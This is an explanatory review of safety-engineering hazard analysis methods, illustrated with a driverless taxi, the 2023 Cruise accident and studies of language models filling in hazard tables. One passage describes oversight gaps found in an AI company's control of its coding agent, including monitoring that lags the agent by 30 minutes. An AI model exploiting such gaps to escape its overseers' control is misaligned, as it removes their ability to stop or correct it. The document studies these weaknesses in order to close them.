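| Group | Share given to "all other problems" | Share after full adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 93 students, full tree | 7.8% | – |
| 29 students, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 14.0% | 46.8% |
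| 26 students, no battery, fuel or engine branch | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 13 mechanics, full tree | 6.0% | – |
| 16 mechanics, no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 21.5% | 44.1% |

People gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. Students whose tree had no ignition branch, for example, blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree. A second study repeated the result and also found that people who saw a pruned tree thought a starting failure of any kind was less likely, which is more worrying for safety work.

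With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41% of those branches' share to "all other problems" and the students about 16%, though the groups of mechanics were very small. Slovic and colleagues therefore seem a little harsh in describing the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* likewise reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a pruned tree but still didn't adjust fully.

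Part of the effect may come from how people sort causes. Someone who sees no ignition branch might reasonably put a loose wire under "battery". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, separated this ambiguity from the difficulty of recalling unlisted causes. They found that ambiguity adds to the error, but considered the difficulty of recall a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. A reviewer of a taxi's fault tree would therefore do well to list some causes before looking at the tree, then check whether it includes them.

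### From one flow to the next

HAZOP gives the team prompts for causes it might not otherwise think of. The chemical industry developed the method for plants full of pipes and tanks. The team divides the system into sections and combines a guide word with a property of each section, so "more" and "pressure" make "more pressure". It then works out what each deviation would lead to. If an accident is possible, the team looks for causes, checks the existing safeguards and recommends changes. The meetings can take several weeks in total.

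Teikari lists seven common guide words: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Analysts of software often add timing words, such as "early" and "late". The following rows cover two flows in a driverless taxi: the object list that the perception software sends to the planner, and the braking command that the planner sends to the brakes.

| Flow | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Possible safeguard |
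|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | No | List omits a pedestrian | Low sun blinds the camera | Taxi does not brake | Brake for any solid object that the lidar finds |
| Object list | More | List shows one pedestrian as two | Reflection in a shop window | Taxi brakes for nobody | Compare camera and lidar positions |
| Object list | Late | Pedestrian appears half a second late | Crowded scene overloads the computer | At 30 miles an hour, taxi travels 6.7 metres further before braking | Slow down when processing falls behind |
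| Object list | Other than | List shows a pedestrian as a signpost | Person stands still in a long coat | Planner does not expect movement | Keep extra distance from uncertain objects |
| Braking command | More | Planner asks for harder braking than the scene needs | Wrong estimate of distance | Car behind hits the taxi | Limit braking force when no collision is close |

The amount of work grows quickly. Ten flows with four properties each and seven guide words make 280 deviations. Many of these are meaningless, but the team still has to consider each one before dismissing it, and a tired team can fill in hundreds of rows without much thought.

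Some software teams use longer prompts. With one that Teikari reports, the team considers what happens if a function continues after the conditions for ending it are met, as when a taxi keeps braking after the pedestrian has crossed. Another prompt, from a Korean project to build a digital reactor protection system, covers a sensor value that is "within range, but wrong". For example, if a lidar puts a car 40 metres away when it is 30 metres away, the reading would pass a simple check for impossible values.

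The Korean engineers combined the methods, using an FMEA to identify the system hazards that software could contribute to and HAZOP to find the parts of the software design most likely to contain defects. They then built a fault tree for each of those parts to locate the error in its logic.

### Adapting the methods to learned components

In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) extended HAZOP to cover how developers make a learned component. They applied it to an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object detector to find a dock and park itself. Their analysis has three levels: the whole system, the development of the model, and the inside of the model. They also added five guide words: wrong, invalid, incomplete, perturbed (for deliberate attacks) and incapable (for data that nobody can label).

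At the system level, the rows look much like those of an ordinary HAZOP. For example, "no action" on the flow from the camera to the classifier could send the robot on an erratic path, and an acoustic guidance system would be a backup. At the development level, the team applies the guide words to steps such as collecting and labelling data. The row for "wrong label" gives human error as the cause, poor accuracy as the consequence, and checking the labels as one remedy. A taxi company could use the same row for pushchairs that its labellers have marked as shopping trolleys. An analysis of the finished car alone would probably not trace this mistake to its source.

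The rows for the inside of the model are less convincing. In one row, the cause of wrong outputs is a network with too few layers, and the remedy is to add more. This is general advice about building networks and does not identify a particular danger. Qi and colleagues suggest that analysts can skip this level if they have dealt with all the hazards at the other two levels. They also admit that the choice of guide words is quite subjective, which makes it hard to link a row at one level to a row at another.

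Analysts who use fault trees must decide what probability to give a learned component. They conventionally leave software mistakes out of the calculation because software does not wear out and gives the same output for the same input. A trained network that no longer learns is just as consistent. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) still gives it a probability, by adding up how often the inputs it gets wrong occur in use. This makes "the network performs too poorly" a basic event like any other, but the probability applies only to one operating distribution, so it must be recalculated if, for example, a driverless taxi moves to a foggier city.

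Pai's example is a system that warns pilots on the ground when their aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The fault tree allows the sign detector to miss a sign in at most 0.0002 of taxiing operations. The detector examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them, so seven misses are enough to lose it. If each image has the same independent chance p of a miss, then

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

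where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. A miss rate of 0.124 per image just meets the limit. Pai requires 0.1, which gives about 0.00005. A network that misses one image in ten can thus be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

The calculation depends on the misses being independent, and Pai acknowledges that they are not, because successive images show nearly the same scene. Suppose one sign in 200 is so faded that the network misses it every time. Those signs alone bring the failure rate to 0.005, or 25 times the limit, even though the network may meet its target miss rate of 0.1 per image. Pai answers that the formula is only for setting requirements, and that testers must check those requirements with realistic, correlated images. The distinction is sound, but an engineer who sees only that the network passed its test on single images could easily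 believe that the whole detector is safe.

FMEA has trouble with learned components because each row needs a failure mode that the team can name. Vision software, unlike a valve, has no short list of ways to fail. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that its performance varies with the weather, the light and the place. "Misses a pedestrian" therefore covers many failures with different frequencies. The team could write separate rows for pedestrians at dusk, in rain or behind an open umbrella, but it couldn't tell when the list was complete. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) consider it impractical to list and quantify every risk in systems built on language models. They still include a version of FMEA, which they say is uncommon in AI, among the methods that could help when risk data are poor.

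Analysing components one by one can miss harm that a system causes when no part of it malfunctions. Koessler and Schuett (2023) similarly suggest in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* that fault trees alone may be too simple for catastrophic risks from AI, which involve interactions between technical, economic and political factors as well as failed components.

When the taxi brakes behind a truck carrying traffic lights, no component has failed, so an FMEA has no obvious row for the event. A fault tree for "taxi stops in moving traffic" could include it, but only if the analyst already knew that trucks sometimes carry traffic lights.

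HAZOP has a better chance, but it is based on the assumption that problems come from deviations from the design intent, so the result depends on how the team words that intent. If the vision software is supposed to report every traffic light, it has done so, and the team has no deviation to discuss. If it is supposed to report the signals that the taxi must obey, the guide word "other than" prompts the team to ask what else might look like one. Someone might then suggest a traffic light on a truck or a picture of one on an advertisement.

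## Analysing control and feedback between components

An analyst who looks for broken parts or departures from the intended design can miss an accident caused by a flaw in the intended design itself. The Mars Polar Lander's software had to shut off the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs in flight also set off the sensors. This was normal, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements. The lander most likely crashed because the software treated this signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

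The sensors, software and engines all worked as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018) use the crash as an example in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method based on the idea that accidents come from inadequate control. A system can lose control because a part breaks, or because working parts affect each other in ways nobody planned for.

Analysts who use STPA describe a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller gives commands to a process and gets feedback about it. The controller can be software, a person or an organization. Its commands depend on its process model, which is its record of the process's state. The lander's process model showed the craft as on the ground while it was still falling.

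### Leveson's case against the older methods

Most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson argues that their assumptions no longer cover the ways accidents happen. Fault trees and FMEA treat an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers try to prevent accidents by making the parts more reliable or putting barriers between them. But in Leveson's view, software usually causes accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended, in circumstances where that is unsafe.

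Leveson's main example is an explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. While operators were restarting a reactor, an unforeseen chemical reaction produced gas. A protective system, working as designed, closed the outlet to the flare to keep liquid out of the flare. The trapped gas built up until the reactor exploded. Everyone involved believed that the catalyst could not react with the liquid they used to warm it. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated the tests. A HAZOP team would surely have discussed "more pressure", but if its members shared the belief about the catalyst, they could easily have missed the reaction as a cause.

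Leveson accepts that HAZOP is powerful and presents STPA as extending the old assumptions about causes. But the paper's claim that nobody has successfully extended the older methods to software in practice seems too broad. The Korean reactor engineers combined FMEA, HAZOP and fault trees to trace software errors, and Qi and colleagues got at least some specific, usable entries from their adapted HAZOP.

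### Four steps applied to one command

Suppose the driverless taxi's planner commands the car to pull over after a collision so that it doesn't block the road. This usually makes the situation safer.

The first step of STPA is to list the losses and hazards. The losses here include injuries, deaths and damage to vehicles. Leveson and Thomas advise limiting the list to about seven to ten hazards for the whole system and not naming components in them, because a hazard such as "brake failure" would narrow the search too early. Two hazards matter for the pull-over command: the taxi moves while a person is trapped under it, or stands still in a live traffic lane. Inverting each hazard gives a safety constraint. The taxi must not move while a person is trapped under it, and it must not stand still in a live lane. After a collision, the planner may be unable to satisfy both constraints.

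The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands whom and what feedback comes back. Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback from each controller's responsibilities, by working out what information a decision depends on and then where that information comes from. Part of the taxi service's structure looks like this:

| Controller | Decision | Information needed | Source of feedback |
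|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Whether to pull over after a collision | Where people near the taxi are, and whether it is already in a safe place | Cameras, lidar, collision detector, map |
| Remote staff | Whether to stop or allow the manoeuvre | What happened, and what the taxi will do next | Video and messages from the taxi |
| Operator's managers | Which collisions the taxi may handle without staff | What taxis did after earlier collisions | Incident reports |

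Just filling in the table can expose a gap. For example, a lidar on the roof can't detect a person under the car, so the planner may have no source of feedback about that person. The diagram shows only that commands and feedback have a route, without assuming that they arrive or that the commands are followed.

In the third step, the analysts work through four ways in which each command can be unsafe.

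| Way of being unsafe | Example for the pull-over command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | After a minor bump with nobody nearby, the planner leaves the taxi where it is | Taxi stands in a live lane |
| Given when harmful | The planner pulls the taxi over while a person is under it | Taxi moves with a person trapped |
| Given at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The planner pulls the taxi over before remote staff have seen the video, which shows a cyclist caught under the bumper | Taxi moves with a person trapped |
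| Given for the wrong duration | The planner ends the manoeuvre halfway, leaving the taxi across two lanes | Taxi stands in a live lane |

Each entry needs a context, because a command that is appropriate after a minor bump can kill a person who is under the car. The context has to be the true state of the world. At this stage, it would be a mistake to write "while the planner wrongly records the road as clear", because that names one cause and draws attention away from the others. Analysts also keep an entry on the list when a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may fail.

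Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. This is plausible, but the claim does not cover the contexts, so someone still has to think of ones such as a person being under the car.

The fourth step is to find loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe one might not take effect. Google, which uses STPA on its own software, looks for causes in the controller's decisions, the feedback it gets, the route its commands take, and the process that carries them out.

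In one entry, the planner pulls the taxi over with a person underneath. The planner's process model is its world model, the running record of what surrounds the taxi, and it might show an empty road. For example, the lidar might lose sight of the person at the moment of impact, and the tracking software might then delete anything the sensors have not detected for a second. The collision detector might report that the taxi hit something, but not where. If the record shows an empty road, pulling over is the correct decision under the planner's rules.

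The rules could also be at fault if they require the taxi to pull over after every light collision, even when a nearby pedestrian has just vanished from the record. Remote staff might order the taxi to stay put, but too late. Or the planner might correctly command the taxi to stay still, but the taxi might roll forward on a hill because its brakes are weak.

Engineers turn these causes into requirements. If a person disappears near the taxi, the tracking software could keep them in the world model until somebody confirms where they are. A sensor could cover the space under the taxi. The taxi could wait for remote staff after any collision that might involve a person, but then it would be stopped in a live lane, as the Waymo car near the Golden Gate Bridge was.

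STPA can also guard against the truck carrying traffic lights before anyone has thought of such a truck. "The planner brakes hard in moving traffic when no signal applies to it" is a fairly obvious entry under "given when harmful". The analysts then look for reasons why the world model might contain a signal that does not apply. They may think of a light on an advertisement or one facing another lane, but not lights carried as cargo. If they then require the software to check each light's position against a map, that requirement will cover the cargo too.

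### The Cruise accident

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Both excluded the company's wider safety practices from their scope. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses them to build a single timeline and draws safety lessons from it. The table lists the main events and the part of the control loop each involves.

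| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event | Part of the control loop |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the pedestrian in the next lane | Planner had not considered a collision between the two |
| 0 | Taxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and the collision detector reports a side impact | Wrong feedback |
| 1.78 | Taxi stops | – |
| 1.83 | Taxi starts to pull over | Command given when harmful |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the taxi already moving | Feedback too late |
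| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel speeds trigger a stop | Feedback from a monitor with another purpose |
| 8.8 | Taxi comes to rest | – |

Because Cruise's software reported a side impact, the taxi did not make an emergency stop, as it would have after a frontal collision. The software treated side collisions as less severe and responded to them by moving the car to the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the lidars could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept the planner from accepting the position. A camera on the left side showed her legs throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not track them. According to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet if the wheel speeds had not triggered the stop.

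The taxi example closely matches the Cruise accident, but this is not evidence that STPA would have prevented it. The example was written with hindsight, which is why it involves the pull-over command and a person under the car. An analyst in 2022 would have had many other commands to examine and no particular reason to focus on this one. An analyst who did raise the scenario might also have struggled to get others to take it seriously. Even after the accident, Cruise staff used phrases such as "insane hypothetical" about tracking a pedestrian through this kind of impact.

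Other methods could also have identified part of the problem. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, but a mislabelled map is a defect in any ordinary sense. A HAZOP team applying the guide word "other than" to the collision detector's report could have recorded "frontal impact reported as side impact". STPA's particular contribution is to make analysts question the pull-over itself. Cruise had added the manoeuvre to reduce risk, so an FMEA would most naturally list it as a remedy.

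An STPA control structure can also include the company and its regulators, and feedback failed there as well. Koopman notes that the remote staff, contractors in Arizona, seem to have known about the dragging almost at once, while the crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning. By the time Cruise briefed officials later that day, more than 100 employees had been told, including some of those giving the briefings. Cruise's staff played or tried to play the full video for officials but did not mention the dragging. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the accident. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles because the collision detection software could wrongly make a car pull over after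 a crash, according to the recall notice, *Cruise Llc*.

### Uses on software and AI

Google first used STPA in 2020, according to slides from SREcon EMEA (2025), a conference for engineers who keep large computer services running. Google's systems have controllers, even though they have no valves or brakes. One is a program that cuts the computing quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share.

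In 2021 this program received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, so it calculated a quota well below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received a message about it, and when the cut took effect it caused a significant outage. The program had processed the figure as its designers intended. Google's engineers had paid close attention to how the program calculated quotas and much less to how the usage figures reached it, a pattern they have since found in many systems.

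This too is an explanation after the event. As evidence that STPA can find problems in advance, Google reports that it found hundreds of scenarios in some of the company's most complex systems, that each analysis took "engineer-weeks", and that engineers could deal with the scenarios before they caused outages. Some of those scenarios might never have led to an outage, so the number is a better measure of how much the method finds than of how much harm it prevents.

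Researchers have also begun to apply STPA to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) cites Rismani and colleagues (2024) as an early example. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts about how AI might affect each part of a control loop, to help analysts with STPA's fourth step. It applies the prompts to an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover one simple kind of loop and leave out, for example, systems with several AI agents.

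Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. They used STPA and two related methods, one for early design concepts and one for drift in everyday practice. From published safety policies and regulations, they found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies in the control structure. For example, the documents named someone who could expand the agent's use but nobody with matching power to restrict it. Monitoring could also lag 30 minutes behind the agent, which acts much faster than that, so a correct order to stop might come too late, just as the remote staff were too late in the Cruise accident. Tests of the model alone would not reveal these problems, which lie in the organization around it. Companies may have filled some of the gaps without publishing the details.

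### Labour, judgement and missing probabilities

STPA takes a lot of work. A control structure with 20 commands gives 80 combinations to examine in the third step, before anyone considers contexts or causes. STPA is also hard to learn. Holthaus describes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* how Google began with a class of 40 people in 2021 and later found that two days were too few to teach people to draw a useful control structure. Only about half of those who registered for a three-day workshop on the whole method attended, and most attendees did not go on to try it on their own systems.

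Leveson replies that the older methods take more work. In the comparison Leveson considers the most scientific so far, done at a fertilizer plant, the STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. But the STPA team included people with over a decade of experience in the method, so the figures don't show what a newly trained team would need. Leveson acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, and calls for more evidence on costs and the performance of trained analysts.

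The results also depend on who does the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts working from the same documents to draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which make judgements open to inspection but do not remove them. According to Leveson and Thomas, analysts who mistake a command for feedback will not examine it as a command in the third step, but they will come across the same problem when they look for faulty feedback in the fourth. This helps with mislabelled arrows, but not with a component that the analysts leave out of the diagram altogether, such as the team that maintains the taxi's maps.

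The most serious objection is that STPA produces no probabilities. Leveson rejects the usual definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and defines it by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints. Calculated failure rates can mislead. One manufacturer calculated that the cells in an aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The handbook adds that software and people do not fail at random, so a probability of failure makes little sense for them.

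This last argument is weaker than it looks, because Pai could assign a vision network a failure probability based on how often the network receives inputs it gets wrong.

Engineers also need to choose among hundreds of scenarios. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they lead to, but in a taxi service a large share lead to someone's death, so this ranking would not separate them. Reducing one of the two hazards of the pull-over command also increases the other. Suppose that one collision in 500 on city streets leaves a person under the taxi, and that a taxi waiting in its lane for remote staff causes a serious crash once in 5,000 times. Waiting is then the better rule. On a freeway, where pedestrians are rare and traffic is fast, the frequencies could easily be reversed, in which case the taxi should move. Engineers can use STPA to identify this choice, but they need at least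 rough frequencies to make it.

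## Imagining failures in groups and with language models

All the methods so far depend on someone thinking of the right failure mode or context. Safety teams use group procedures to collect ideas from more people, and in the last few years they have started asking large language models too. The table shows four common procedures.

| Procedure | What the group starts with | What the group does | What it produces |
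|---|---|---|---|
| Premortem | A plan that is nearly ready | Assumes that the plan has failed and writes down why | Reasons for failure and changes to the plan |
| Scenario analysis | A decision and a date some years ahead | Picks the main uncertainties and writes a story for each combination | A few contrasting futures, with dangers and early signs |
| Futures wheel | One change or event | Asks repeatedly what would happen next | A branching map of consequences |
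| Delphi survey | Precise questions and a panel of experts | Answers anonymously, reads a summary of the answers and revises | A group estimate or ranking, with reasons |

### A premortem on the taxi service

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes an exercise in which the leader briefs the team on the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, including ones they would normally be too tactful to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager then looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

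Klein designed the exercise for people who have doubts but keep quiet. In one session, a team was discussing software for planning air campaigns. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

Suppose the driverless taxi service plans to start serving a football stadium. The leader tells five employees that it is now next March, that someone died near the stadium after a match, and that the city has suspended the service. They write for ten minutes and read out their reasons:

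| Employee | Reason for the failure | Possible change to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor of remote staff | Forty taxis asked for help at once when the crowd came out | Limit the number of taxis to what the shift can handle |
| Vision engineer | The software did not recognize a fan wrapped in a large flag | Record test images at a match |
| Map editor | Police closed a street, and a taxi followed its map into the crowd | Get the closure plan before every match |
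| Mechanic | Smoke from flares coated the lidar, and the washer tank was empty | Refill the tanks before evening matches |
| City liaison officer | A private car hit a fan who was walking around a stopped taxi | Agree on pick-up bays off the road |

Some of these reasons could be used in other analyses. The fan in the flag could be a new row in a HAZOP, and the crowd could be a context for the third step of STPA. The mechanic's reason is especially useful because nobody else in the room knows when the depot refills the washer tanks. Similarly, a roadworks contractor would be more likely than a sixth engineer to mention trucks loaded with traffic lights.

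### What experiments on premortems found

Klein cites a single experiment, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein says this means they were better able to "correctly identify" reasons, but *The premortem*, a review of the research, notes that the experimenters did not assess the quality of the reasons. A team that would have listed 20 reasons might list 26, and the extra six could all be far-fetched.

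Later experiments often measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students, divided among five conditions, assess a lockdown plan for H1N1 flu. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. After the students proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott had 53 students assess a university's response to a possible security breach. Confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task. With another 43 students, they found no difference between premortems done alone and in groups, though a sample that small could miss one. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, which these experiments did not test.

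Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came closer to testing whether premortems find rare failures. They assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or premortems. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The plan came from a real case in which planners had missed some hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic problems. A panel of senior academics scored the teams' risks for creativity and plausibility, and checked which ones matched the problems in the real case. Premortem teams named more risks that scored well on both scales and were better at finding the problems the real planners had missed. This is encouraging, but the study used only one plan, and another might have given a different result.

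Peabody's 2017 master's thesis, *Improving Planning*, measured what people did after planning. Working in teams, 52 Army cadets completed six timed field exercises, planning half of the exercises with a premortem and half with a standard military procedure. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls, fixated less on one approach and took no longer. *Premortem light*, which describes an experiment of the same design, also reports better plans with the premortem. However, fouls in a field exercise are common mistakes that show up within minutes, so the result provides little evidence about failures that occur once in millions of miles.

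The thesis also compares the premortem with imagining the worst case. Among 72 people assessing their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions, but of different kinds. In a third experiment, with 82 people and an unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. A team with time for two sessions would therefore probably get a more varied list by using both methods than by holding two premortems.

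Evidence from real projects comes mainly from organizations that already like the method. EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and credited them with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks.

In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer report four experiments in which 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but the people who did them more often blamed their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They also did no more than other participants to improve their results.

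Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, found something similar in drafts of 35 AI research papers with statements about possible harms. Some researchers placed the responsibility on users or on engineers who might misuse the work. In the stadium premortem, the explanation that a private car hit a fan also places the responsibility on someone else. The group will go on to consider pick-up bays only if someone asks why the taxi had stopped where people had to walk around it.

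### Scenarios, futures wheels and Delphi surveys

A premortem needs a plan that could fail, while scenario analysis suits decisions whose consequences depend on how the world changes. The group lists the forces that could affect the decision and picks two that are both very important and hard to predict. For a driverless taxi service looking five years ahead, these might be how many other driverless fleets use the same streets and how reliable the mobile network is. The group chooses two possibilities for each force, combines them into four futures, and writes a short story about each future.

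In the future with many fleets and a poor network, a storm cuts off several hundred cars from three companies, and they all stop on the same main roads. Each company had planned only for its own cars. The group might then propose a joint agreement on clearing roads, and track the length of network outages as an early sign. The choice of uncertainties also limits the method, because a danger that depends on neither of them, such as a mislabelled map, looks the same in all four futures and can easily go unmentioned.

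To make a futures wheel, the group writes one change in the middle of a sheet of paper and asks what would happen next. It then asks the same question about every answer, usually for three rounds. For example, if the taxis start running all night, more passengers fall asleep in them. Remote staff who can't wake a passenger call an ambulance, and crews busy with sleeping passengers reach a heart attack late. Unlike backcasting, the wheel works forward from a cause. It grows quickly, because four answers to every question make 84 consequences in three rounds (4 + 16 + 64).

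A Delphi survey is for questions that need answers from several experts. Suppose eight people estimate in how many of 100,000 trips a passenger will open a door into the path of a cyclist. Their first answers range from 2 to 200. The organizer circulates the range, the median and their reasons, without names. One reason, from a former cycle courier, is that people leaving bars often get out on the traffic side. Everyone then answers again, and the range might narrow to between 20 and 120.

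Anonymity lets a junior engineer contradict the head of safety, and the written reasons spread knowledge that only one person had. But a panel can agree and still be wrong, because some panellists may move towards the median just to avoid standing out. Deciding how much weight to give each expert's estimate is a separate problem.

### A futures wheel with AI agents

In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) had language models fill in futures wheels for four consumer applications: a chatbot companion, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app that connects providers of assisted dying with people who want to end their lives.

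Six agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini each received an attitude to AI, from "alarmed" to "enthusiastic". Each agent separately listed immediate consequences, then second-order ones, then consequences for society at large. The agents sorted their results into risks and benefits, and another model removed duplicates. The attitudes were meant to balance the results, because over 90% of the final consequences in a pilot without them were risks.

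The researchers ran the process 30 times for each application. An average run produced 86 consequences for the toy and 110 for the griefbot, which reduced to 27 and 47 unique risks. The other two applications fell in between. The researchers then asked 170 professionals, including designers, developers and lawyers, to rate a selection of the agents' risks from 1 to 5. Across the four applications, average ratings were 3.57 to 3.84 for likelihood, 3.51 to 3.70 for severity and 2.64 to 2.99 for novelty. The professionals considered 93% of the risks systemic, meaning they would affect society widely. Seven senior specialists, who judged the three less mature applications, put the share at about 75%.

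For comparison, 42 experts and 42 laypeople filled in futures wheels themselves, some with AI help available. Experts without AI help named 7 to 17 risks per application, and usually fewer than half of these were systemic (12% for the griefbot). Another 120 professionals rated the risks people named as less novel than the agents' risks, but more likely and more severe.

The numbers differ partly because each person worked alone, while each run combined the lists of six agents. Different people also rated the two sets of risks. More importantly, the ratings measure how convincing a risk sounds, and nobody yet knows which risks will occur.

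The results are also hard to apply to a taxi. One griefbot risk was that lawsuits about avatars would overload courts worldwide, but a safety engineer needs to know which command would hurt someone and in what circumstances. The agents produced few technical risks and no environmental ones. The specialists added 19 risks, many more concrete, such as a child telling the toy about abuse without any school or police officer finding out. They also said starting from the agents' list was easier than starting from a blank page.

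### Panels of simulated experts

Some researchers use language models in place of human experts on a Delphi panel. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), each panellist is a language model with its own persona. It reads the evidence, gives an estimate with reasons, and revises it after receiving anonymous feedback on the previous round. A model also acts as the mediator. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes a panel of 50 experts in 40 roles, including a technology futurist and a macroeconomist, all of them instances of GPT-4o-mini.

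Fifty simulated panellists can find far fewer hazards than 50 people if the panellists all have the same gaps. Suppose each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of thinking of a certain hazard. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. But if the panellists are copies of one model that learned nothing relevant in training, the chance stays near zero, however many personas the model is given. This is a common-cause failure, like the mud that covers both of a taxi's sensors. Fröhling and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem when the number of unique risks levelled off after about 20 runs.

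According to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), simulated experts' estimates have correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. Participants found this promising, but some doubted that it would hold for new and highly technical subjects. Correlation is also a weak test for risk estimates, because estimates that are all ten times too high correlate perfectly with the right ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses human experts in one Delphi study and simulated experts in another, which lets researchers compare the two sets of estimates directly.

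### Filling in hazard tables

For safety-critical systems, researchers usually give the model a more specific task. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, warns that simply asking for a list of hazards often produces inconsistently structured answers that are hard to trace. A HAZOP or STPA table provides a consistent structure.

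Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, use GPT-4o for the last two steps of STPA, where just 20 commands can lead to 320 loss scenarios. Engineers still define the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. They give these to the model, with the diagram as an image, and it proposes 50 entries at a time, each linked to the relevant hazards or losses. An engineer deletes the entries that don't fit the system and adds others. The researchers tested this on a case study from Leveson and Thomas's handbook, which has been public since 2018, so the answers may have been in the model's training data.

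The same problem affects informal tests. If someone asks a model today what could confuse a self-driving car, it may well mention a truck carrying traffic lights, but only because people have already written about one.

A full table can also look more complete than it is. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), a program creates a slot for every combination of controller, command and way of being unsafe, and a language model fills them in. When the researchers analysed their own tool this way with Claude Opus 4.8, the model filled all 156 slots and linked each to a hazard. It marked none as inapplicable, which is suspicious because most systems have some harmless combinations. In the same paper, models from five companies analysed three hardware systems, and the most thorough model was more than three times as thorough as the least.

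### How many of the hazards are real

Researchers have few good hazard analyses to compare the models' output with. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, relied on experts' opinions because few industrial HAZOP studies are available. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) notes the lack of a structured collection of STPA results. Completeness is therefore much harder to measure than the share of a model's suggestions that make sense.

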